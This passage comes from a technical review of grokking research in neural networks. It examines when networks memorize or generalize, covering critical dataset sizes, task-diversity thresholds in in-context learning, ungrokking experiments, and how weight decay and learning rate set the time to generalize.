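That holds across all possible rows, but in a small random sample, one neighbour will happen to predict the new cell slightly better than chance. These differences shrink roughly as 1/√D. In 100 coin tosses, the share of heads is typically off from 50% by 5 percentage points, and in 10,000 tosses by half a point. A small dataset may therefore give the network an easy first step towards Rule 90 that a large one doesn't.

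To test this, the researchers trained networks on rows with 13 to 15 ones out of 20, which makes single cells informative about the next row. These networks learned Rule 90 in far fewer updates at large dataset sizes, even though they were tested on ordinary random rows. In another experiment with 2,000 examples, the researchers chose starting rows so that no single cell predicted the next row's cells. The networks then took longer on average to fit their training data. But choosing rows this way also changed other properties of the rows, and the experiment measured training accuracy rather than generalization. In the Needleman-Wunsch task, So and colleagues haven't measured comparable patterns.

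Evidence from a related task suggests that useful single-input patterns aren't the whole explanation. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied a task with 20 inputs of +1 or −1, where the label is the product of six of them. They used the whole dataset for every update, so each step was one pass through the data regardless of dataset size. The network still learned faster from less data, needing about 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples and more than 2,000 with all of the roughly one million possible inputs. Fewer passes per example therefore can't be the only reason larger datasets can slow learning.

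The team then removed the chance patterns from the small dataset, so that every input was balanced and none was correlated with the label, but the dataset kept its advantage. Adding the same patterns to fresh data gave only a small speed-up. Liu, Goel and colleagues argue that random sampling instead helps by making the output layer grow faster relative to the first layer, which speeds up learning in the first layer. Training on a small dataset with random labels helped about as much, although those labels contain no information about the rule. Adjusting the starting weights or learning rates of individual layers removed much of the small dataset's advantage.

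### Too few examples to determine the rule

The efficiency model explains the minimum dataset size by how large the network's weights must be to implement the rule. A simpler explanation is that a smaller dataset doesn't contain enough information to determine the rule. Liu and colleagues worked this out for ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, which has 55 examples if 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 count as one.

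In their toy model, the network represents each number i by a learned list of values E_i, called an embedding. It adds the embeddings of the two inputs, and a second part, the decoder, turns the sum into an answer. Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, which both equal 14. If the decoder gives different answers for different sums, it can fit both examples only if

E_6 + E_8 = E_5 + E_9

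Every pair of training examples with the same answer gives an equation of this kind. With enough equations, the only solution is to place the ten embeddings evenly along a line. The network then also gets new sums right, because each new sum lands at the same point as a training example with the same answer. With too few equations, some embeddings can move freely, and the training data don't determine the answers to new sums.

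Counting unknowns and equations shows where this should happen. There are ten unknown positions along one dimension. The equations leave the starting point and the spacing free, so eight independent equations are needed to determine the rest. A random 40% of the table has 22 examples with about 14 different answers, which gives at most about 22 − 14 = 8 independent equations. Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a random training set determines the line and found that it rises sharply at about 40%. The time that real networks took to form the line also changed sharply there.

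The same model explains why T_gen falls with D. Near the solution, each error in the positions shrinks exponentially, and the slowest one sets the learning time:

T_gen ∝ 1/(μη)

Here μ measures how strongly the equations correct that slowest error. Below the critical fraction, μ is usually zero, and when it is zero the network never finds the line. Just above the critical fraction, μ is small and learning is slow. More examples make μ larger on average, which shortens the learning time. Real networks followed this trend but did not match the exact predicted times. The generalizing solution is the same at every D, but the network generally moves towards it faster with a larger dataset.

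The 40% figure is specific to this small table. By the same count, ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 112 would need at least about 250 of 6,441 examples, or 4%. These figures are minimums because the model has addition built in. An ordinary network has to learn how to combine its inputs, so it may need many more examples.

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses how many examples a two-layer network needs to learn addition modulo p. Early in training, the network is in the lazy regime and behaves like a kernel method, which predicts new answers from a fixed measure of similarity to the training examples. Addition is not built into the network, which treats the p numbers as arbitrary symbols, so an addition table with shuffled symbols is just as hard to learn. A fixed similarity measure would have to work for all these shuffled tables at once. Mohamadi and colleagues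 prove that the squared error in this regime therefore stays high unless the training set covers a constant fraction of all p² pairs.

Once the network has left the lazy regime, about p^(5/3) training examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for it to generalize if it fits them with a large enough margin relative to its largest weight. As in the account by Kumar and colleagues, grokking can occur at intermediate dataset sizes, here between p^(5/3) and a constant fraction of p².

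Doubling the modulus p quadruples the table but multiplies p^(5/3) by only 3.2, so the fraction of the table needed should fall as the table grows. It should fall by 28% from modulus 149 to 397, but Bi and colleagues found no clear change. The limit of 40,000 updates may explain this, since training made fewer passes over the larger tables. The theory also shows only that p^(5/3) examples are enough, not that they are necessary. Its lower bound for the lazy regime applies to squared error, and a network can have a high squared error and still rank the right answer first.

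### Telling the explanations apart

Measuring T_gen at different dataset sizes can't show whether networks memorize small datasets because the data contain too little information or because the general rule is inefficient. Both explanations are consistent with memorization at small D, delayed generalization at larger D, and little delay with plenty of data. Neither predicts that the minimum dataset size depends on the strength of weight decay.

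Experiments that change the network while keeping the data fixed are more informative. They suggest that the data alone don't set the minimum number of examples needed to generalize, because different networks need different amounts. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, found that wider transformers needed fewer examples for modular addition. Zhu and colleagues found that wider and deeper networks needed more examples on film reviews. But wider networks may just learn faster, as Kataria's did, and so generalize from less data within the time limit.

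Very long runs can show that a dataset contains enough information for a network to generalize. In a long run by Varma and colleagues, a network generalized from 12% of the addition table, so missing information is unlikely to explain why a much shorter run by Nanda and colleagues failed with 20%.

The two models differ most clearly in what they predict for a network that has already learned the rule and then trains on fewer examples. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, removing examples only removes equations. Equally spaced embeddings still satisfy the remaining equations, so nothing in the model would make them change. The efficiency model predicts that the network will return to memorizing, or "ungrok", if the dataset is smaller than D_crit. Varma and colleagues observed this, and missing information alone doesn't explain it. There could still be a separate minimum dataset size set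 by information, because very small datasets might not determine the rule, while somewhat larger ones might determine it but leave it less efficient than memorizing.

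## Experiments that vary the number of tasks in in-context learning

When a network learns an addition table, the number of examples D sets both how much there is to memorize and how much evidence there is for the rule. In-context learning lets researchers separate the two by fixing the number of distinct tasks, K, and generating as many new training sequences from those tasks as they like. The network hardly ever sees the same sequence twice, so it can memorize only the tasks themselves.

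### Two ideal predictors

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found the first clear threshold of this kind in linear regression. Each task is a list w of eight random numbers. A training sequence contains up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is another list of eight random numbers and y is w·x (the products of matching entries, added up) plus noise. The same w applies throughout a sequence, but the network never sees it and has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it.

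The best possible memorizing predictor knows the K training tasks and works out how well each one explains the pairs so far. Its estimate of w is an average of the K stored lists, in which each task has a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of the task's squared errors) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. If one task's squared errors add up to 2 more than another's, it gets e^(−4), or about 2%, of the other's weight. This predictor does use the prompt, but only to identify a task it has stored. On a new task, it still returns a mixture of old ones.

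The best generalizing predictor is ridge regression, a standard method for fitting noisy data. It chooses the w that minimizes

(sum of squared errors) + σ² × (sum of the squared entries of w)

It stores no tasks, so it works equally well on old and new ones.

Both predictors are Bayesian, meaning that they combine the evidence in the prompt with a prior assumption about which tasks can occur. The memorizing predictor's prior allows only the K training tasks, while ridge regression's prior allows any list of numbers. The narrower prior is correct during training, so the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss. On modular addition, by contrast, both solutions can fit the training data perfectly.

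### The threshold in regression

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences for each number of tasks they tested. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions became closer to those of ridge regression, which made them more accurate on new tasks but left its training loss above the minimum.

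The transformer approached ridge regression at much smaller K than the memorizing predictor did, which is evidence that it learned a rule. Getting closer to ridge regression as K grows is not sufficient evidence, because the memorizing predictor does so too, since a large enough collection of stored tasks contains something similar to almost any new one.

To locate a threshold in the number of tasks, the team kept that number fixed and trained on more sequences per task. The extra sequences moved the network towards the memorizing predictor below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it. The threshold fell between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, whether the extra sequences came from larger batches or longer training.

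A smaller transformer, with half as many layers and half the width, had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks. The larger network has about eight times as many weights and a threshold six to eleven times higher, which is roughly what a storage limit would produce. But larger networks may also memorize faster, which would raise a kinetic threshold too.

Raventós and colleagues also recorded when the smaller network's predictions came closest to ridge regression. Up to 1,024 tasks, this time grew as K^0.47, where K is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled it. With more tasks, the predictions were still getting closer when training stopped after 2 million updates, long after the power law predicts they would be closest. Something therefore does change near the threshold, but the experiment can't show that the predictions would never move away from ridge regression with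 longer training.

### In-context learning that fades

Below the threshold, the smaller network first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) made this kind of fading widely known in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Their transformers learned to classify items by copying labels from the context, but lost this ability after enough further training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* credits an earlier study by Chan and others with observing the fading first.

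*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* explains the task threshold and the fading with one trade-off. The researchers tested this explanation on linear regression, a noisy version of Nguyen and Reddy's classification task, and a guessing game with urns. Each urn holds balls of several colours in fixed proportions, and the network predicts the colour of the next ball. The memorizing predictor compares the draws so far with the urns used in training. The generalizing predictor adds one to each colour's count and converts the counts to proportions. With eight colours and 3 red balls in 10 draws, it gives red a probability of 4/18, or 22%.

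The theory describes the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The memorizing predictor's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γ t^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

Here t is the number of updates, ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average training loss, and ΔC is the penalty for its greater complexity. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed each predictor's program, together with any table of tasks it needs, using four methods and took the smallest file size. They raised the two predictors' sizes to a power β before taking the difference. The form of the penalty comes from an assumption that networks favour solutions with short descriptions.

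Early in training, t is small and the complexity penalty dominates, so the network behaves like the simpler, generalizing predictor. The evidence in favour of the memorizing predictor grows with every update, though more slowly than t itself, because α is above zero. Eventually this evidence outweighs the penalty and in-context generalization fades. The two terms balance when η = 0, which gives the fade time

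t_fade = (ΔC / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks lengthens the table, which raises ΔC. It also makes the two predictors more alike, which lowers ΔL. Both changes delay the fading. For example, if α were 0.5, doubling ΔC/ΔL would quadruple the fade time.

The same formula gives a threshold in the number of tasks, K. If every run stops after 100,000 updates, networks with a shorter fade time will have memorized, and the rest will still generalize. Longer training moves the threshold to a larger K. If the two predictors become almost identical, ΔL approaches zero, and the fade time can become longer than any feasible run.

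### How well the trade-off predicts

The researchers fitted the theory's three quantities, α, β and γ, separately for each of 72 combinations of task, context length, number of dimensions and network width. Each combination had 11 training runs, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks. They fitted on 80% of the points (each a value of K at a certain stage of training) and held out the other 20%.

The theory's predictions explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' outputs on regression. Average agreement was 0.92 on classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 on the urn game. These are very good results for a theory with only three fitted numbers. The researchers also describe the match on held-out points as almost perfect, but their averages combine fitted and held-out points. The held-out points also came from the same grid of runs, so they test whether the theory can fill gaps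 in a set of measurements, not whether it can predict a new network.

The fitted β fell exponentially as the MLP became wider, so the penalty for complexity was smaller in wider networks and they memorized more. This agrees with the regression experiments, where the larger network had a higher threshold. But the theory did not predict how β would change with width, because the researchers fitted β separately for each width.

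File size was also a poor measure of complexity in some cases. In the three classification settings with 16-dimensional items, the transformers memorized small numbers of items more readily than the theory predicted, so the researchers had to multiply the size of the generalizing program by five to get a good fit. The theory leaves out the very start of training, when the network resembles neither predictor.

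The prediction about fade time was harder to test because it required very long runs. The researchers trained networks on the urn game for 100,000 updates with up to 128 urns, 2 million with 256 and 10 million with 512, while gradually lowering the learning rate. As predicted, the fade time grew faster than K. However, the two longest fade times departed from the predicted curve because the networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than expected.

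With a constant learning rate, some networks appeared to stop partway between the two predictors, although the theory predicts that they will end up memorizing. Lowering the learning rate helped, but not reliably. In one regression experiment, this worked when the learning rate rose to its peak over the first 500 updates but failed when it rose over the first 5,000. The theory therefore predicts how fade time depends on K better than it predicts whether a particular network will finish the change.

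*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also claims to refute Raventós and colleagues' conclusion that longer training above the threshold only brings a network closer to ridge regression. In regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network approached both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, but it approached the memorizing predictor faster, so by relative distance it was moving towards memorizing.

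This result falls short of refuting Raventós and colleagues, who measured the absolute distance to ridge regression, which did shrink in these runs. The task counts were also well below the threshold of 2,900 they found in their own small network, although the two set-ups differ in noise and context length. The disagreement is about what would happen in much longer runs with many more tasks, and neither study trained long enough to settle it.

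### Two thresholds in one network

Gibson and colleagues looked for separate thresholds for the solution a network learns early and the one it ends up with. Their tasks were Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and 100 transition probabilities. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict each next state in sequences of up to 256 states from K such chains.

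The generalizing solution looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the same sequence. The memorizing solution uses the sequence to identify the chain and then retrieves that chain's stored table. It comes close to its best performance with about 100 states of context, while the generalizing solution needs around 10,000 to become comparable. With sequences of 256 states, memorizing therefore gives a clearly lower training loss.

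Every network first used a crude rule that predicts each state from its overall frequency in the sequence. If the number of chains, K, was below a threshold K₁* of about 94, the network then started to memorize. Above the threshold, it abruptly learned to use transitions between states, and the time this took did not depend on K. At K = 94, some of the 64 seeds learned the generalizing solution early, while the others had not learned it after 50,000 updates. Nguyen and Reddy found a similar split between seeds near their own kinetic threshold.

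Two interventions tested whether K₁* depends on learning speed:

- To delay generalization, the researchers reduced the gradient for one essential step, attention to the previous state, to a tenth of its normal size. K₁* roughly doubled.
- To speed up memorization, they gave the network's last MLP a signal that identified the chain behind each sequence. K₁* rose about tenfold.

In separate checks, each change mainly affected the solution it targeted. The delay is the cleaner test because the identifying signal removes part of the memorizing task, which makes memorization easier as well as faster.

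Weight decay probably doesn't explain K₁*, because at the settings used it would shrink an unsupported weight by about 1% over the 10,000 updates in which the team measured the threshold.

### When the network never returns to memorizing

Above K₁*, a network that had learned to generalize could still memorize later. The team measured the time between the two events, counting memorization from the point at which the training loss fell below the best loss possible for the generalizing predictor. This waiting time grew approximately as

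waiting time ∝ (K₂* − K)^(−2)

with K₂* at about 7,000 chains. By this power law alone, the wait with 3,500 chains is four times as long as with very few, and with 6,300 chains it is 100 times as long. At K₂* it becomes infinite, so the network should generalize permanently.

The value of 7,000 comes from extrapolating a curve fitted to the medians of four seeds. A second estimate used the share of chains that each network memorized. Above about 256 chains, the networks could memorize only some of them, and a linear fit to the shrinking share reaches zero at about 5,000. The two estimates are close enough to suggest a real limit. Gibson and colleagues still present K₂* as a hypothesis, because a loss that is still falling slowly might eventually cross the line.

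They attribute K₂* to limited capacity. In a reduced model with only the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves the stored tables lowered the threshold tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that identifies the chain hardly changed it.

A rough calculation for the full transformer supports the same conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that a transformer stores 0.5 to 1 bit per weight, so this one, with about 100,000 weights, could store 50,000 to 100,000 bits. At 7,000 chains, that is 7 to 14 bits per chain, far too few for a table of 100 probabilities. At 256 chains, where memorization first became incomplete, it is about 2 to 4 bits per probability.

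According to the trade-off theory, the fade time could also diverge because the memorizing predictor loses its advantage as K grows. This probably isn't what happens with the Markov chains. Gibson and colleagues calculated the losses of the ideal predictors and found that the gap between memorizing and generalizing stayed fairly stable over a broad range of K. An ideal memorizer would therefore keep its advantage, but the network can't store enough information to match it.

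### Whether the thresholds reconcile the two theories

Gibson and colleagues write that their results reconcile two competing views of the transition, one based on a race between learning speeds and the other on a limit on capacity. K₁* is good evidence for the kinetic model, but K₂* is not the efficiency model's D_crit, because they attribute it to limited capacity and did not compare weight norms.

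The results do fit the picture from modular addition, in which one threshold determines the first solution and another the final one. With Markov chains the two thresholds come in the opposite order, which changes what happens between them:

| Number of tasks or examples | Threshold for the first solution is lower (Markov chains) | Threshold for the final solution is lower (modular addition) |
|---|---|---|
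| Below both | Memorizes | Memorizes |
| Between them | Generalizes, then memorizes (fading) | Memorizes, then generalizes (grokking) |
| Above both | Generalizes | Generalizes |

The final solution probably depends on training loss as well as weight norm. On modular addition, the memorizing and generalizing solutions both fit the training data, so weight norm can determine which one the network learns. With Markov chains, memorizing gives a lower training loss, which can outweigh a larger norm as long as the network has enough capacity to memorize.

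This would also explain why, without an extra penalty on the attention head, copying faded in the noisy version of Nguyen and Reddy's task but did not in the original. Copying and memorizing can both reduce the loss almost to zero when the context contains an exact match, but memorizing has an advantage when the match is noisy.

If training does minimize the sum of training loss and weight penalty, the efficiency model covers the special case in which both solutions fit the data equally well. Its prediction that D_crit does not depend on weight decay should then fail when memorizing has a lower loss but a larger norm, because stronger weight decay would penalize the larger norm more and favour the rule at smaller K. Raventós and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowered their task threshold considerably, but they measured it in runs of limited length, where weight decay may also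 have changed how fast the network learned each solution. A more direct test would be to measure the weight norms of both solutions on the Markov chains and check whether K₂* changes with the strength of weight decay.

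## Ungrokking and semi-grokking as tests of a critical dataset size

When a network fails to generalize in a sweep over dataset sizes, it is hard to tell whether it will keep memorizing or would generalize with more training. An ungrokking experiment can distinguish the two because it takes a network that already generalizes and continues training it on a smaller dataset. If the network then stops generalizing, the cause can't be that it needed more time to learn the rule.

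Varma and colleagues also used the efficiency model to predict ungrokking and semi-grokking, which to their knowledge nobody had reported before. Successfully predicting something new is stronger evidence than explaining something already known. However, the predictions and results appeared in the same paper, so the claim that the predictions came first rests on the team's own account.

Other theories of grokking don't predict ungrokking as well. In an online discussion of the paper by Varma and colleagues, one member of the team argued that most of these theories predict nothing about it. The theory of Liu and colleagues implies that it shouldn't happen. Another theory treats grokking as a random walk among solutions that fit the training data. Under that theory, a network might drift away from the rule even if the dataset stayed the same. This never happened in the Varma team's experiments,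 although they often trained networks for much longer than grokking required.

### Shrinking the dataset after generalization

The researchers trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 pairs of addition modulo 113, then continued training on a small subset and tested on the other pairs. In one sweep, they used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs (3 to 12% of all pairs), each about 25% larger than the last, with ten seeds per size.

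Every network started at 100% test accuracy. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. With about 800 to 1,000 pairs, some runs ended near 70% test accuracy, and with more pairs, test accuracy mostly stayed high. The change from high to near-zero accuracy was sharp, as the theory predicts around D_crit.

The team describes the starting networks as containing only the generalizing solution, which is evidence against the possibility that they forgot answers memorized in the first stage, when they saw every test pair. This description fits the team's finding that the rotations dominate in networks trained on large datasets. Memorizing also doesn't explain the middling results, because a subset of 900 pairs contains the mirror images of only about 7% of the others, far too few for 70% accuracy.

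Weight decay could also have erased what the network had learned about numbers that no longer appeared in the training data. This would have had little effect, because a subset of 390 pairs contains each number about seven times on average and leaves out hardly any.

The team repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, including other modular operations and permutations, training for 100,000 further steps on each subset. Test accuracy fell below 100% in many cases, often to nearly zero. Where it stayed high, the subsets may have been too large or 100,000 steps too few.

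### Forgetting without new data

Catastrophic forgetting usually follows training on new examples, which can push the weights away from values that an old task needs. In ungrokking, the researchers only remove examples. The rule still gives the right answer to every remaining example, so the network must switch to memorizing for some other reason, such as the lower weight norm of memorizing.

The model also predicts that D_crit does not depend on the strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues varied weight decay on modular addition and found that the curves of final test accuracy against subset size were almost the same. On most of the other tasks, accuracy also dropped at the same subset size regardless of weight decay. If weight decay alone removed the learned rule, stronger decay should have removed it on larger subsets as well.

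One experiment seems to contradict this. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a 12,000-parameter network from random weights on 80% of the addition table modulo 10.

| Weight decay | Share of runs that grokked | Mean best accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 2% |

The study describes ten seeds per setting, which can't produce a share of 27%, so that figure probably includes other runs. Even so, weight decay clearly changed how often networks generalized from the same amount of data.

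This experiment measures how often a network finds the rule, which can depend on weight decay even if D_crit does not. But it shows that a critical size measured by training from random weights may vary with weight decay. The prediction must also fail once weight decay is strong enough to prevent a network from fitting its training data at all.

### What the kinetic model predicts

The kinetic model explains which solution a network learns first, so it needs a small extension to cover a network that already has the rule. Let w_G and w_M be the amounts that the generalizing and memorizing solutions add to the correct logit on training examples, and let e be the probability that the network gives to wrong answers. Without regularization, a simple version is

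dw_G/dt = r_G e

dw_M/dt = r_M e

where r_G and r_M are the two learning speeds. Neither strength ever shrinks. If the rule puts the correct logit 10 above the other 112, e is about 0.5%, so memorizing starts about 200 times more slowly than in an untrained network. To match the rule, the memorizing solution would also have to add at least 10 to the correct logit. By then, e would be over 20,000 times smaller still. Even if memorizing is much faster to learn, the model therefore predicts no ungrokking in a run of ordinary length.

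Uniform weight decay of strength α changes the equations to

dw_G/dt = r_G (e − αP_G² w_G)

dw_M/dt = r_M (e − αP_M² w_M)

Here P_G and P_M are the weight norms from the efficiency model. Both strengths stop changing when

w_G P_G² = w_M P_M²

The learning speeds and α cancel, leaving the same balance as in the simplest version of the efficiency model, where norm grows in proportion to logits. With uniform weight decay, the extended kinetic model therefore predicts ungrokking below D_crit, and the learning speeds affect only how long it takes.

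The measured sizes also show that learning speed alone doesn't decide which solution a network ends up with. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, networks trained on 50% of the table, or about 6,400 pairs, still memorized first. If the faster solution always won, networks that already had the rule should have lost it on any smaller subset. In the ungrokking experiments, networks lost the rule only at roughly 900 pairs.

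An ungrokking experiment without weight decay would be a useful further test. The kinetic model predicts that the network would keep the rule. If gradient descent also favours efficient solutions, as Varma and colleagues suspect, the network might still lose the rule, but more slowly.

### Semi-grokking from random weights

Semi-grokking is harder to produce because the time to generalize rises steeply as the dataset shrinks. Training at D_crit was impractical, so Varma and colleagues chose sizes slightly above their estimate of it. They hoped random differences between seeds would make the two solutions equally efficient in a few of the runs. They trained ten seeds at each of 20 sizes, evenly spaced from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs.

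At least six of the 200 runs ended at middling test accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, sometimes on several plateaus, before generalizing fully.

Six runs are weak evidence that a mixture of the two solutions can be permanent. The researchers guess that, with more training, many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalized fully and many of the runs that had not generalized would have done so at least partly. In the long training run with 1,532 pairs, the weight norm fell suddenly as test accuracy rose from its plateau to 100%. The researchers suggest that the network had found a more efficient version of the rule. The run that ended at 83% remains partly unexplained. Its test accuracy spiked several times before settling, and its training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range.

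The ungrokking runs are better evidence for mixtures. Among runs with similar weight norms, final test accuracy changed smoothly with subset size. This could happen if the rule outweighed memorizing on more and more inputs as the subset grew. The researchers also estimated how much each solution added to the correct logit. The ratio of the rule's contribution to that of memorizing rose steadily by six orders of magnitude as the subset grew.

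That is far steeper than the simplest version of the efficiency model implies. If P_M² grows in proportion to D, the ratio should rise only about fourfold between 390 and 1,494 pairs. Part of the discrepancy may come from the measurement, which is unreliable in networks that contain both solutions. But the theory's numerical predictions also did poorly elsewhere. In the online discussion, a member of Varma's team wrote that they had expected a power law between weight norm and logits, and that nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict it. The theory successfully predicted the direction and sharpness of the changes, but not their size.

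### Why the critical size depends on the starting point

The two experiments point to different critical sizes. Ungrokking runs reached about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a semi-grokking run reached the same accuracy with about 2,000. If D_crit were a fixed property of the task and architecture, these sizes should be similar. This mismatch is one reason Varma and colleagues call D_crit oversimplified.

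Training on the full table may produce a more efficient version of the rule than training on 2,000 pairs. A network that starts with this version can keep it on a smaller dataset. A modest difference in efficiency would explain the whole gap. If P_M² grows in proportion to D, D_crit is proportional to P_G², so a rule that needs 40 to 60% more weight norm has a critical size 2 to 2.5 times as large.

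Selection probably makes the gap look larger than it is. The team searched above the typical D_crit for seeds that produced an unusually inefficient rule or unusually efficient memorization. A network that semi-grokked at 2,000 pairs is therefore atypical and likely had a high critical size.

Unfinished training would widen the gap. A network that starts from random weights may still be moving towards the rule when its run ends, which makes the critical size look too large, while one that starts with the rule may still be losing it, which makes the critical size look too small. The first error is probably more important here, because Varma and colleagues found that starting from the rule gave a lower final training loss than starting from random weights in all the ungrokking runs. The networks that started from random weights had therefore not reached the best solution available.

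More training might not help if a network is stuck. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) studied three-layer linear networks with two features to learn. Networks that started from random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. With the same training settings, a network that started from a checkpoint that had learned only one feature took about 5,500 epochs to learn the other, even though having both gave a lower total loss.

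The weight penalty in this model has the same form as in the efficiency model with κ = 3, where a missing solution can't grow gradually from nothing. The parallel is only suggestive, because Ersoy and Wiesner trapped the network by changing the strength of the penalty, not the size of the dataset. Noise from small batches also helped their networks escape, while Varma and colleagues used full-batch training, which has no such noise.

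The learning rate can also affect whether a network memorizes or generalizes from the same amount of data. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyses two-layer networks in which each hidden unit moves towards one of several peaks of a function that depends on the training data. Some peaks correspond to rotations and others to memorized examples, and both kinds can exist near the boundary between memorizing and generalizing. On addition modulo 127 with 20% of the table, networks learned the rotations at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorized at 0.005.

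Tian's theory also offers a different explanation of ungrokking. For a prime modulus p, on the order of p log p examples are enough to preserve the peaks for the rotations. Those peaks may disappear on a much smaller dataset, and nothing would then keep the network from losing the rule. This sample size doesn't depend on weight decay, so the explanation is consistent with the matching curves of Varma and colleagues. But Tian derives it for a stage of training in which the hidden units still learn independently of one another. It is less clear whether it applies to a network that has already learned the whole rule.

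### Later work

There has been little follow-up, and no direct replication of either experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026. In the online discussion, a member of the Varma et al. team estimated that getting first results on how D_crit changes with network size would take about a week, but said the team had moved on to other work.

The critical sizes in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* and in the work of Zhu and colleagues come from networks trained from random weights, so a network that has already learned the rule may keep it when trained further on much smaller datasets.

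The closest later result concerns language models. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a small transformer on web text and tested whether it continued "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he". In one run, accuracy reached 94% by step 925 but was close to zero by step 3,500, with no training data removed. When trained on a collection of simple stories, where "she" follows female names and similar cues much more often, the model kept preferring "she" in all nine runs.

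Replacing the pronouns that supported the rule with "he" destroyed the rule, and replacing a larger share of them had a larger effect. But adding supporting evidence to the web text, at up to three times its density in the stories, did not bring the rule back. Frequent supporting evidence alone is therefore not enough to preserve a rule.

Despite its name, this result does not test D_crit, because the rule was replaced by another general pattern, the overall preference for "he" in web text, rather than by stored answers for individual examples. Li and Sreedhar also attribute the loss of the rule to how often the data support it, whereas the efficiency model attributes such a loss to the weight norm each solution needs.

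## How weight decay and learning rate change the time to generalize

In the efficiency model, the strength of weight decay doesn't change D_crit, but it should change how long a network takes to move from the memorizing solution to the generalizing one. Several studies from 2026 try to predict that time. Most start from the fact that weight decay shrinks weights at a fixed rate, so a network that has memorized with large weights needs a certain number of updates to make them small. The resulting formula contains the learning rate, the weight decay and two weight norms, but not the dataset size.

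### The contraction law

Suppose that once a network has memorized its training data, the gradient no longer matters and only AdamW's decay, a factor of 1 − ηλ per update, changes the weights. After t updates, the weight norm is then (1 − ηλ)^t times its starting value, or about e^(−ηλt). Setting this equal to the norm of the generalizing solution and solving for t gives

T_grok − T_mem ≈ log(memorizing norm / generalizing norm) / (ηλ)

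where log is the natural logarithm. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a fourfold drop in norm takes about 1,390 updates. Halving either η or λ doubles that time. The norms matter much less because they are inside a logarithm, so a memorizing norm twice as large adds only about 690 updates.

Most of the studies use the squared norm, written V, which shrinks by a fraction of about 2ηλ per update, twice as fast as the norm. The predicted delay, log(V_mem/V_post)/(2ηλ), is the same as for the norm because squaring the ratio of norms also doubles its logarithm.

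The assumption about the gradient can't be quite right. If the gradient did nothing, all the weights would shrink by the same factor. In a simple network without bias terms, the logits would shrink too, but the network would keep giving the same answers. Generalizing also requires changing the weights relative to one another, and only the gradient can do that. The law therefore relies on the assumption that the network will be able to use the general rule once the norm is low enough.

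### Tests on freely trained networks

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the law in 293 runs, 258 of them on modular addition. Most runs trained one-layer transformers with AdamW on half of the table and used 99% accuracy as the threshold for both T_mem and T_grok.

The team first varied weight decay at modulus 97. All ten seeds generalized at each of the four values in this table. The delays are approximate, worked back from the adjusted times they report.

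| Weight decay λ | Mean T_grok | Approximate delay | log(V_mem/V_post) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 | 12,100 | 1.94 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | 4,200 | 2.37 |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | 2,100 | 2.40 |
| 1.0 | 2,100 | 990 | 2.28 |

A linear fit against 1/λ explains 97% of the variance in T_grok. But T_grok is only six times as long at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1, while proportionality to 1/λ would make it ten times as long. Changes in the norm ratio explain only part of this gap, lowering the predicted factor from 10 to 8.5, although Truong and colleagues say they explain all of it.

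A better explanation is that T_grok includes the time needed to memorize, which roughly doubled as weight decay increased. The delay between memorizing and generalizing fell about twelvefold, somewhat more than the law predicts.

The learning rate results fit less well. A straight line in 1/η reportedly explains 92% of the variance, but it gives negative times at the two highest learning rates. Lowering η by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001, made generalization take about 120 times as long. The norm ratio V_mem/V_post would have to grow from about 10 to several hundred thousand to explain this departure from proportionality on its own.

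### How well the norm ratio predicts the delay

The contraction law differs from a simple rule that smaller η and λ mean slower learning because it includes the logarithm of the norm ratio. The team tested this logarithmic term by varying the modulus from 53 to 127 with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. In separate runs at modulus 97, they had found that V shrank by a fraction of about 0.00141 per update.

V_mem was 7.5 times V_post at modulus 127 and 28.5 times at modulus 53. Dividing the natural logarithms of these ratios, 2.01 and 3.35, by 0.00141 gives predicted delays of about 1,400 and 2,400 updates. The measured delays averaged 585 and 2,086 updates.

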